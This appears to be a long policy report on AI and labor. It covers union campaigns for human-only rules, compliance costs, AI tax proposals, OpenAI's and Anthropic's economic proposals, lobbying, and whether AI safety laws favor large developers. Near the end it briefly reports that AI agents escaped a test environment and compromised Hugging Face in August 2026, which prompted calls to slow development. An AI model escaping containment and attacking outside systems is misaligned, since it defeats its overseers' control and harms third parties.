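- In Massachusetts, the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, backed a bill to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. It was then before a legislative committee.
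- In Oregon, the nurses' association supported a bill to stop AI from using the title "nurse" or its abbreviations. The legislature passed it.
- In California, the state labor federation supported a bill to prevent employers from relying mainly on AI when they discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad.

The longest fight has been over trucks in California. Newsom vetoed bills to require a safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks in 2023 and again in 2024. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then wrote regulations that let companies apply for permits to test and deploy heavy trucks with no driver. Teamsters California sued the department over the regulations in August 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). The union says about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the regulations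 (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Other states are also writing rules for these trucks, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes growing public wariness as companies move from testing to deployment.

Professional associations have had more success than the Teamsters in these cases. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, supported the therapy ban. Legislators may find it easier to protect a title or a form of care that already requires a license than to stop companies from using vehicles they have invested billions of dollars in. But these are only a few cases, and California has not refused every request. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom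 signed laws intended to protect workers from those risks on September 30, 2026.

National campaigns have asked for less specific protections. In a spring 2026 letter to Congress, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO and its allies asked for minimum national worker protections that states could exceed. They warned about discrimination, loss of privacy and economic insecurity, but did not ask Congress to reserve any particular job for people.

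#### The case for these rules

Supporters make separate arguments about safety and jobs. Paul Feeney, the state senator who introduced the Massachusetts bill, combined them when he called for rules that "keep people safe and employed". Because supporters make the jobs argument openly, their intent is easier to establish than that of the English mill owners or Amazon. The Teamsters plainly want to stop a technology that competes with their members, but their safety argument could still be right.

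A loaded truck can kill several people in one crash, and a driving system with a good record in ordinary traffic may still fail in rare conditions that its developers did not test. A person on board could stop the truck, warn other drivers or help the injured. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely requires them to act. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety operator had been streaming a television show. A legislator who cared only about safety might therefore prefer a limit on crashes per mile that also applied to human drivers.

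Supporters of the ban on chatbot therapy argue that a chatbot can miss signs that someone is suicidal, and that no licensing board can discipline it. This argument is strong when the alternative is a good therapist, but weaker for people who cannot find or afford one, since the ban may leave them with no help.

Rules that slow the adoption of AI can be defended as protecting jobs, whatever their effect on safety. In the Philadelphia Inquirer article, Seth Harris, a former adviser to President Biden on labor, considers it reasonable to limit risks to workers even though AI's effects on employment remain uncertain. A driver who loses a job at 55 may never find another that pays as well, and slower adoption would give such people time to retire or retrain. Critics answer that the delay hurts everyone else. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that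 supports the technology industry, argues in the same article that the AFL-CIO's efforts would slow wage growth, and that Congress should improve programs for displaced workers instead. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) calls the California lawsuit obstructionist and contrasts it with the Teamsters' history of adapting to new technology.

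### Does AI make paperwork cheaper?

A rule that treats people and AI alike can still favor AI if software does the paperwork for less. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI agents will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. Their examples include tracking changes in the law, turning them into company procedures, training staff, filing reports and writing to regulators. They expect three kinds of burden to remain: physical work such as guarding a data center, tasks that the law requires a person to do, and mandatory waiting periods, such as a six-month delay before a product's release.

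As in the example of the two-hour review, the advantage disappears if human bookkeepers can use equally cheap software. But software does not always remove it, for two reasons. The first is the setup cost. If setup costs $600 a year, a bookkeeper with ten clients pays $60 per client, while an AI service with 10,000 clients pays six cents. A start-up with ten clients and no human staff would have the same disadvantage, because it comes from being small.

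The other reason is specific to people. An AI service can record each step of its work automatically, but a bookkeeper has to tell the software what she did and why. If a rule required a written reason for every correction to the accounts, each one might take her three minutes, however good her software was. Rules that demand detailed records of the work itself are therefore the most likely to burden human practices more than automated ones, even if whoever wrote them never thought about AI.

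A required signature costs an AI service more than a human practice. If a qualified accountant must read and sign each client's accounts, the AI service has to hire one, while a human practice already employs one. After that, 15 minutes of reading costs both about the same.

For most businesses, the possible gain from avoiding regulatory costs is modest. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. Even if an AI-based company avoided all of that cost and its human-staffed competitors avoided none, its advantage would be less than a fifth of what the employer's payroll tax adds to a salary. But regulatory costs vary widely between firms. Financial companies in the United States and Canada spend an estimated $61 billion a year on preventing financial crime, so automated compliance could matter far more in banking than in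 bookkeeping.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, also propose an "automatability trigger," which delays a rule until it is cheap to obey. In their example, a law restricting the export of AI models that could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen takes effect only after the secretary of commerce finds that an automated test can identify such models for at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. This would limit the cost for small companies as well as large ones. But harmful models could arrive before the test does, and O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that regulators may struggle to measure whether compliance has become cheap enough.

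The same idea could apply to human businesses. A legislature could delay a new reporting duty for bookkeepers until affordable software could do most of the work, which would remove much of the advantage the rule might otherwise give an AI service.

### Proposals to tax AI

Replacing workers with AI could also reduce tax revenue. At Acemoglu and colleagues' average income tax rate, the government collects about $15,200 in payroll and income tax on the bookkeeper's $60,000 salary. If the AI service earned a 20% profit on the same $60,000, it would owe at most $2,520 in corporate tax, although its staff and suppliers would also pay tax. Rapid growth from AI could still raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, according to an estimate from Yale's Budget Lab quoted in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about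 twice as large if workers kept their present share of income.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a tax on AI companies in May 2026. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) argues that a business in effect gets a tax break when it replaces a worker, because it stops paying payroll tax. He would tax AI providers on the computing power they use and the tokens their models process (the pieces of text by which they usually bill customers). The rate would be higher for AI used by large corporations, and Congress could adjust it to keep AI from raising unemployment. The money would pay for a jobs program like the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. Casar accepts that the tax might slow AI adoption and sees this as partly an advantage.

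Tokens are hard to tax. Wamhoff and colleagues note that each company defines tokens differently, so the same request can produce different counts in different models, and a company could change its definition to lower its bill. Casar includes computing power in the tax to prevent this. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose audits instead. Inspectors would first check token counts from outside, then tax companies at standard rates, and finally examine the models. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where customers use AI rather than where the computers are, so that countries without data centers could also raise money.

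Another idea is to tax companies that replace workers with machines. Supporters of the tax mean to protect workers, but it could hurt established employers and help newcomers, including AI start-ups. A call center that replaced 200 people with chatbots would owe the tax, but a new competitor that had used chatbots from the start would not, because it had replaced nobody. Wamhoff and colleagues raise this problem but offer no simple solution.

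In *The future of tax policy* (2026), economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood support taxing tokens, digital services and robot services when the final customer is a member of the public, but not when a business uses them. They oppose taxes on robots and computing power, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. A tax on business use would also build up along the supply chain, because each company would pass it on to the next. Korinek and Lockwood would consider taxing the resources that AI accumulates only if AI systems one day ran companies themselves and reinvested most of the proceeds. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the article.

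By this standard, the part of Casar's tax that falls on businesses is a mistake. But a tax that only consumers pay would exempt the accounting firm, so it would not change the firm's choice between a bookkeeper and an AI service. Korinek and Lockwood's plan would narrow the tax gap only as far as the new revenue paid for lower taxes on wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues would prefer to correct the taxes on labor and capital directly. If that is impossible, they suggest an automation tax of about 10% on machines that do work better suited to people. Businesses would then automate such a task only if it cut costs by more than 10%, and employment would rise by about 1.1%.

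Equal tax rates would not make a person and an AI service cost the same. If the service charged $6,000 for the work the bookkeeper is paid $60,000 to do, a 7.65% tax would add $459 to its price. The tax would have to be almost 980% to raise that price to the bookkeeper's after-tax cost of $64,590.

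## Do AI companies ask for rules that make human workers more expensive?

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals on work would make human labor cheaper relative to AI. A few could do the opposite, depending on who pays for them. Neither company has published a request for a rule designed to burden human workers, and no documented campaign by either for such a rule has come to light. There is less evidence on other AI companies.

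In April 2026, OpenAI released a paper of ideas for an economy in which AI is more capable than people. The announcement, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In June, Anthropic (2026) released its Economic Policy Framework, which sets out measures for three levels of US unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak.

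| Proposal | Company | Likely effect on labor's cost relative to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week at full pay | OpenAI | None if output holds, otherwise higher |
| Portable benefits | OpenAI | Lower if the public pays, higher if employers pay more |
| Less tax on labor, more on capital | OpenAI | Lower |
| Taxes on automated labor | OpenAI | Lower |
| Easier entry to licensed occupations | Anthropic | Lower |
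| Tax credits for retaining workers | Anthropic | Lower for businesses that adopt AI |
| Wage insurance | Anthropic | Slightly lower |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Anthropic | Higher if payroll taxes pay for them |
| Rules to slow displacement | Anthropic | Could go either way |

### OpenAI on hours and benefits

The 32-hour week with no cut in pay looks most like a rule that makes human workers more expensive. Someone who earns $1,000 a week would go from $25 an hour for 40 hours to $31.25 an hour for 32, an increase of 25%.

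OpenAI attaches conditions that could cancel the increase in labor costs. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* reports that the company wants governments to offer employers and unions incentives to run "time-bound" pilots that "hold output and service levels constant". The saved hours would then become a permanent shorter week, paid time off, or both. If a worker paid $1,000 a week finishes 40 hours' work in 32 hours, her employer still pays $1,000 for the same output. But if her output per hour rose by only 10%, she would finish 35.2 hours' work in that time, and each unit of output would cost almost 14% more.

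AI tools are an obvious way to fit five days' work into four, so OpenAI could profit from the four-day-week pilots even if they didn't make labor more expensive.

A compulsory shorter week could raise costs more for companies that rely on human workers. *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (Sataua, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano for a 32-hour week without cuts to weekly pay or benefits. If such a law raised hourly labor costs by 25% and nobody worked faster, it would add $7.50 to the human-staffed company's cost per claim in the insurance example and 75 cents to the AI-heavy company's. Lobbying by an AI developer for a compulsory week would therefore be much better evidence of the strategy than OpenAI's pilots are.

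Portable benefits are health insurance, retirement savings and training that stay with workers when they change jobs. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes them but doesn't settle who would pay. If taxpayers took over the cost of health insurance, hiring would become cheaper, and a business with 52 full-time workers would lose one reason to cut its staff below 50. If every employer had to contribute for each hour worked, hiring part-time staff who now get no benefits would become more expensive.

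The same list includes faster expansion of the electricity grid and a "Right to AI", meaning affordable access for everyone. Grid expansion could help OpenAI compete with human labor by making power easier to get, and a Right to AI could help by widening its market, but neither would raise the cost of employing people.

### Taxes on AI and its profits

OpenAI's suggestions would narrow the current tax gap between labor and AI. The company suggests higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, as well as "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). It also wants governments to rely less on taxes on pay and to give employers wage-linked incentives to retain and retrain workers, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

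Cheaper labor might reduce OpenAI's sales in some markets but raise them in others. Suppose the government abolished the employer's payroll tax and employers kept the whole saving. The accounting firm's cost for its $60,000 bookkeeper would fall by 7.1%. With the invented elasticities used earlier, AI purchases would fall by about 4.3% in bookkeeping but rise by about 3.4% in tutoring, where cheaper lessons would attract more students and tutors would buy more AI to prepare the extra lessons. A developer that sold mainly to businesses like the tutoring company could support lower taxes on labor out of self-interest.

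Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the better-known tax proposal. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently and greatly reduced the demand for labor. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports the proposal less conditionally, as a call for governments to tax AI companies.

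Such a tax would make labor more competitive only if it fell on the use of AI. Suppose the AI service earns a $12,000 profit on its $60,000 fee. An extra 10% tax on profit would take $1,200, but the most profitable price would stay the same, so the service would have little reason to charge more. A 10% tax on its revenue would take $6,000 and could push the fee up by about as much.

Anthropic has cautiously discussed taxes of the second kind. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) says that taxes on computing power or tokens "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce Anthropic's own revenue and profit, and lists them among ideas for responding to moderate job losses. By June 2026, levies on AI use appeared only among the options for unprecedented unemployment, and Anthropic said it was not ready to advocate any of those options. This change may not be a retreat, because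 the earlier list collected other people's ideas, which Anthropic did not fully endorse.

Amodei has also given rich people a self-interested reason to accept higher taxes. According to Fortune (2026), he argued in January that billionaires who refused to support a good version of a tax would get a bad one "designed by a mob". By the same reasoning, a developer might propose a tax on itself to avoid a heavier one, which would limit its own costs without making human workers pay.

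### Anthropic on jobs

Anthropic's licensing proposal is hard to reconcile with a plan to make human labor more expensive. It would give federal money to states that recognize one another's licenses or make it quicker to qualify. More people could then enter licensed occupations, which should lower the price of their work.

States that took the money could not weaken the rules on what licensed workers may do or who supervises them. A company that wanted to sell AI therapy or AI legal advice would presumably want those rules removed. But Anthropic could still benefit where the law requires a professional to check AI's work, as in the earlier example of medical reports.

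Wage insurance would also make some workers cheaper to hire. When a displaced worker took a lower-paying job, the government would pay part of the difference between the old and new wages. If it covered half, someone who had earned $60,000 could accept a $40,000 job and still receive $50,000. More people would take such jobs, so employers could fill them without raising pay. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. American research found that more people returned to work, but studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

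The tax credits for retaining workers would favor companies that adopt AI over competitors that keep workers in their old jobs. To qualify, a company would have to move workers into substantially different roles when it adopts AI. In the earlier tax example, the bookkeeper cost the accounting firm $3,626 a year more than the AI service after tax. A credit of that size would cover the difference, but the firm would get it only if it bought AI and gave the bookkeeper other work, such as advising clients.

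The credit would therefore favor businesses that adopt AI over those that don't. It would do this with public money rather than by raising anyone's costs, and workers who might otherwise lose their jobs would also benefit. Anthropic warns that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and lead to fraud.

Two of the measures for 10% unemployment could make labor more expensive. The first is longer unemployment benefits, which would add to the cost of employing people if they were funded like current benefits, partly through employers' payroll taxes. Funding them through general taxation or government borrowing would avoid this.

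The second is a set of regulations and incentives to slow the replacement of workers. Anthropic wants them to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. Suppose the government charged companies $20,000 for each worker they replaced with AI. Established companies would have a reason to delay replacing workers. But an employer that saw a 50% chance of replacing a new recruit within five years would expect the charge to add about $2,000 a year to the cost of employing her. A start-up that had used AI from the beginning would never pay the charge, because it would not have replaced anyone.

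Uniform rules would not solve this problem. But Anthropic has not specified the rule, so it is too early to tell whether the rule would favor AI-based competitors in this way. A temporary subsidy for keeping existing workers would slow displacement without penalizing new hires.

### Do the companies mean it?

Critics doubt that the companies expect their more ambitious ideas to become law. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who said OpenAI's ideas would require fundamental social change and called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI policy, did not think the ideas were wrong, but said officials had heard most of them in 2023 and the difficulty was turning them into working programs.

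Anthropic faces similar suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposals would bring new accusations of marketing and of trying to lock in its dominance. The accusation about dominance concerns its proposals on AI safety more than those on jobs.

OpenAI's defenders reply that someone has to start the discussion. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* calls the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything policymakers have produced. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI has more at stake in the outcome than anyone, but that its paper deserves to be taken seriously because governments have fallen behind. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, thinks policy must be "as transformative" as the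 technology.

The companies have committed some money to these ideas. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to an early-career fellowship program. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the framework. Grants and fellowships show more commitment than a paper alone, but they do not show that either company will lobby for a tax on itself. Leicht suggested that the industry instead use its lobbyists and political donations to advance this agenda.

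If the critics are right, the proposals are poor evidence of what the companies want, including whether OpenAI wants labor to be cheaper. They would also be poor evidence of a plan to make labor more expensive, because a rule raises rivals' costs only if it passes.

### A fee on foreign workers

AI companies came closest to supporting more expensive human labor in offhand remarks by two chief executives. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreigners. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that aligning financial incentives in skilled immigration "seems good" to him, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he was "glad to see President Trump making the moves he's making" (Munis, 2026, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*).

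The fee would matter least to companies that hire a few very highly paid people. Spread over a three-year visa, it comes to about $33,300 a year, which adds 22% to the cost of an engineer who earns $150,000 but only 3% to that of an AI researcher who earns $1 million. The fee also makes some human programmers more expensive, and AI developers sell software that does programmers' work.

The hiring figures fit this difference. Munis compared certified H-1B applications in the first quarter of 2026 with those of a year earlier. Nvidia's rose by 19%, OpenAI's more than tripled, and Anthropic's went from roughly 10 to nearly 60. Applications fell steeply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which employ far more people. Total applications for the next year's visas fell from 343,981 to 211,600, which suggests that many smaller employers also stopped applying.

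But growth alone could explain much of the increase at OpenAI and Anthropic. The applications also include people changing jobs within the United States, for whom employers mostly did not owe the fee. Altman and Huang were commenting on a policy Trump had already announced, so their remarks are not evidence that either company asked for it. Huang had a reason to please the president, whose administration controls exports of Nvidia's chips. He also acknowledged that his family could not have afforded such a fee.

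A federal judge in Boston struck down the fee in June 2026 as a tax that Congress had not authorized, although a court in Washington, D.C., had upheld it in another case. The fee was already due to expire that September.

### Other companies and their lobbying

Lobbying totals for the other large AI companies don't show what labor policies they want. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The article describes the companies' aims as limiting regulation and influencing rules on data centers and advanced models. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk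 antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. AI companies, executives and investors gave far more to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, over $180 million according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, so this money does not all support the same policies.

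These totals are not evidence of a campaign against human labor, but they don't rule one out. Federal lobbying reports list the subjects and bills a company discussed, but the company does not have to state which side it took. The reports also leave out lobbying in the states, which write most of the rules on professional licenses. For example, if a company spent money lobbying for a stricter state licensing exam for accountants, its federal total would not include that spending.

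Large technology companies have a reason not to ask for rules that make all workers more expensive. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI but also have very large workforces, so a higher payroll tax or a mandatory shorter work week would cost them a great deal. They would gain more from a rule that applied only to an occupation in which they employ few people.

Large companies that deploy AI have similar reasons for caution. Angelo reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has gone further than most AI developers by saying that the government should be able to block layoffs caused by AI. Such a power would restrict his own bank more than a new competitor with hardly any staff.

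Autonomous-truck companies are the most natural candidates for the strategy, because they employ few drivers and compete directly with companies that employ many. Federal rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift. If owning a truck costs $330 a day, that limit makes the cost $30 per hour of driving, and a ten-hour limit would raise it to $33. A driverless truck could keep going through the night. The industry could argue that a shorter limit would improve safety, and it might be right, since tired drivers cause crashes. In the California dispute, however, the companies' interest was in removing the person from the cab, which would lower their own costs without changing the rules for human drivers.

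## Do AI safety laws favor the largest developers?

The AI safety laws that American states have passed so far probably don't favor the largest developers, because the main duties apply only to companies with very large revenues or models. Other rules could. Licensing would make it harder to enter the market, and limits on openly released models would remove cheap competitors. Chip controls already raise costs for Chinese developers, and some American developers have publicly campaigned for them.

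### Compliance costs and company size

The earlier estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022). The paper combines data on the occupations at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. For example, all of a compliance officer's salary might count as a regulatory cost, but only a small part of an accountant's. The paper's estimates for the average firm range from 1.3% to 3.3% of the wage bill.

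Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of wages spent on regulatory compliance peaks at firms with around 500 employees, where it is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. For example, if the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, firms with around 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The smallest firms would spend the largest share if compliance costs were mostly fixed.

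The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* explains the pattern, using a version of the study written with Michael Simkovic. Many rules exempt small firms, and these exemptions account for 97% of the difference in regulatory costs between small and mid-sized firms. The researchers found little evidence that inspectors were more lenient with small firms. Few additional rules take effect above 500 employees, and larger firms can spread their fixed costs over more staff.

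The method probably understates the burden on the smallest firms. It counts the wages of employees, so it misses an outside lawyer's fees and the time an owner spends on forms. It also leaves out businesses that never opened because of the rules.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018 and applies to businesses of almost any size, appears to have hurt small technology companies more than large ones. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world that were more and less exposed to the law through their European customers. Profits fell by about 8% at exposed companies and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

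In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

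The GDPR also seems to have kept newcomers out. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. After the law took effect, about a third of the apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss to the public was proportionally smaller.

Google and Facebook lobbied to weaken the GDPR while the EU was writing it, so they may have gained market share from a law they did not want.

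### Whom the AI laws cover

AI safety laws define the largest developers by revenue, the computing power used to train a model, or both. The table gives the thresholds and main duties of four laws. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; above $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
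| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and follow copyright law; above 10²⁵, also assess serious risks and report incidents |

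California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

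An example shows how much the revenue threshold matters. Suppose writing a safety framework, testing models and filing reports costs a developer of any size $2 million a year.

| Developer's revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The smallest developer pays nothing under the exemption, so the law gives it a slight advantage. Without the exemption, the cost could drive that developer out of the market, and the others could profit, as in the model of fixed costs. The developer just above the threshold pays the most relative to its revenue, much like the firms with 500 employees in Trebbi and Zhang's data. But a cost of 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to drive any developer out.

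A revenue threshold exempts well-funded companies with little revenue as well as small ones. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. California's law would not have required it to publish a safety framework, no matter how powerful its models were.

A threshold based only on computing power, like the EU's, can cover companies with little revenue. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would then cost about $14 million, which many well-funded start-ups can afford, while 10²⁶ would cost about $139 million. As chips improve, the same number of operations becomes cheaper, and the EU's law will cover smaller developers unless the European Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

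The EU also regulates AI according to how people use it. A company that sells AI for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, must have a quality management system even if the company is small. In 2021, a study for the European Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company with €2 million in annual revenue would spend 3.6% of it on maintenance, while one with €2 billion would spend about 0.004%. Companies that already have a similar system would pay less, and large companies are more likely to have one. This part of the law could therefore favor large companies in a way that the state laws on frontier models do not.

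Exempt start-ups may also bear some indirect costs. A bank that buys AI from a large developer may come to expect a safety framework and an audit report, and ask a start-up for the same. The start-up could legally refuse, but it might lose the sale.

### The licensing proposal of 2023

The idea that AI companies want regulation to protect themselves from competitors dates largely from May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the US Senate. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a license from a developer that broke safety rules. OpenAI was then the leading developer, and licensing would probably have made it harder for others to catch up. A newcomer would have had to satisfy the agency before selling such a model, and would have lost money each month it waited.

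Altman also asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source developers. He repeated the point later that month in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, written with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but warned against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* lists licenses and audits among the burdens they wanted to avoid for less capable systems.

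With such an exemption, the license would not have affected a start-up with a small model. It could still have affected the few companies rich enough to challenge OpenAI at the frontier, whose competition had the most effect on OpenAI's prices. Altman's exemption therefore weakens the accusation that he wanted to burden start-ups, but not the one that he wanted to hold back serious competitors.

However, TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk, a classification that would have brought stricter duties. Wei and colleagues note that many AI companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

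### SB 1047 and the charge against Anthropic

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that came close to becoming law, would have mainly burdened large developers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models under their control. They could also have been liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take reasonable care.

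OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though they should have supported it if its main effect had been to protect large developers from small ones. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, supported it.

Many start-up investors also opposed the bill, even though it exempted most start-ups. They feared that the threat of liability would stop Meta and others from releasing large models that start-ups could use for free. A law that exempts small companies can therefore still raise their costs by affecting their suppliers.

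Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exempting small developers protects competition, but the law then doesn't cover a small developer whose model turns out to be harmful.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the audits and the liability, and Anthropic endorsed it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws he thought were damaging start-ups.

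Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The first answer is strong for SB 53. The second is weaker, because Anthropic could value start-ups that buy its models, such as an accounting start-up, and still not want to lose revenue to start-ups that train their own.

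Anthropic might still have gained from SB 53, but too little to explain its support for the law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would force "competitors . . . to be operating at that level." Anthropic already published a safety framework, so SB 53 added little to its costs and may have added more to those of large competitors that did less. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published frameworks by then, and the expense was tiny compared with their revenue.

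### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers asked for limits on their own most advanced models. In August, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

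Amodei published a plan for slowing development that same month. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Musk both welcomed it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and outside evaluators who work inside each company. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.

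On November 30, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

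#### Who would gain from a slower race?

The effect on competition depends on these missing details. Suppose developer A reaches each new level of ability six months before developer B and charges a high price until B catches up.

- With a fixed ceiling on ability, A reaches the ceiling first, but B joins it six months later and A's advantage disappears.
- With a speed limit that delays both developers equally, A keeps its six-month lead.
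- With a duty to prove that safeguards work, A's lead could grow. If the proof takes A three months and B nine, B arrives a year after A instead of six months.

A leading developer that wanted to burden its competitors would therefore ask for strict proof of safeguards rather than a permanent limit. Under OpenAI's proposal, each limit holds until a developer shows that it has adequate safeguards. Amodei's outline includes tests, audits and speed limits. Either proposal could help a leader with a large safety staff but hurt one that wanted to move faster than anyone else.

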